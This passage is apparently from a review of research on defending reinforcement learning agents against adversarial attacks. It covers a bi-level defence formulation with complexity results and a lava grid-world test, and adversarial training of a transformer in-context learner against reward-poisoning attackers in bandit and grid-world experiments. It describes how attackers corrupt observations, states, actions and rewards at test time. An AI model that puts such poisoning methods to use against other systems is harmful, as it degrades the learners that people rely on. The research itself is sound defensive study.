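where BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best responses and V is the victim's return. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the victim assumes the worst one. The attacker may change the state, the victim's observation, its action or its reward, and may want either to harm the victim or to make it follow a target policy. These attacks disrupt a policy in use, so the defence is for a victim that plans ahead rather than one that adapts to whatever feedback it receives.

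How hard the victim's problem is depends mainly on whether the attacker can change what the victim observes:

| Setting | Complexity of the defence |
|---|---|
| The attacker can change observations | NP-hard in general, even to approximate |
| The victim always sees the true state, and the attacker wants to minimise its return | Polynomial |
| The victim always sees the true state, the number of steps is finite, and the attacker may have any goal | Polynomial |

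The two polynomial cases also require that rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker can't change them. They are easy to solve because the attacker acts after seeing the victim's action, so the victim gains nothing by randomising. The victim can work backwards from the last step, predicting the attacker's response to each action and choosing the action with the best outcome. In implicit poisoning, the peer and the victim move simultaneously, so randomising matters.

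Suppose an attacker in the one-shot game can replace a with b before the action takes effect, but can't change no-op. Playing a may then earn 0, so a victim defending against the swap plays no-op and earns 0.7. A victim that overlooks the swap plays a and earns 0. If the attacker can't actually make the swap, a victim that defends against it earns 0.3 less than it would have by playing a. The defence also gives an attacker who wants the victim to play no-op that result without an attack.

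McMahan and colleagues test the defence on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions. The victim's usual route is worth 3. Attacks on its observations, the state and its actions reduce this to −100, 0 and −160 respectively. With the defence, the victim passes between the two regions and keeps the full 3, because this route is as short as the original. That won't be true everywhere, and the victim also has to know which regions are unmonitored. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even the best defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker, and recommend better detection to limit what the attacker can do.

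### Training against attackers

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a defence instead of deriving one. Their victim is a transformer trained on many related tasks. Its weights are fixed once it is in use, but it adapts to each new task using a record of its recent actions and rewards, so an attacker who corrupts those rewards at test time interferes with its learning.

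The researchers start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), an existing model that learns to predict the optimal action from a record of past interactions. They then train it alongside 200 attackers, one for each training task. In each round, the model acts while the attackers corrupt some of its rewards, and it learns to predict the optimal action from the corrupted record. The attackers have no target policy. They learn to lower the model's true return, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. This training approximates another bi-level problem, with the model on the upper level and the attackers' best responses on the lower.

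The main test used bandits with five arms and 500 steps, and the attacker could corrupt 40% of the rewards. The table shows total regret, so lower is better. The last row is for a bandit algorithm designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
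| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training more than halved the regret under a trained attacker and slightly worsened performance when there was no attack. But a random attack within the same budget did more damage to the adversarially trained model than its own trained attacker did. The regret of 24.2 under the trained attacker is therefore not a worst case, and the training can't have come close to an equilibrium in which each attacker does as much harm as it can.

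The model's defence also depends on training against the right kind of attacker. The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to each arm's reward. An adaptive attacker, which takes the model's earlier actions into account, raised the regret to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but increased the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Misjudging the attacker's budget mattered less against trained attackers. A model trained with a budget of 1 had a regret of 34.9 against a trained attacker with a budget of 5, but 69.8 against a random attack of the same size.

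The results were similar but weaker in a small grid world with two goals. When each model faced an attacker trained against it, the average return was 242 with adversarial training and 144 without. With no attack, adversarial training lowered the return from 307 to 267.

The method needs clean practice tasks and an oracle that supplies the optimal action in each. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's actions in the bandit test with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. They suggest training on recorded data with simulated attacks instead, but that would still require nearly optimal actions to learn from.
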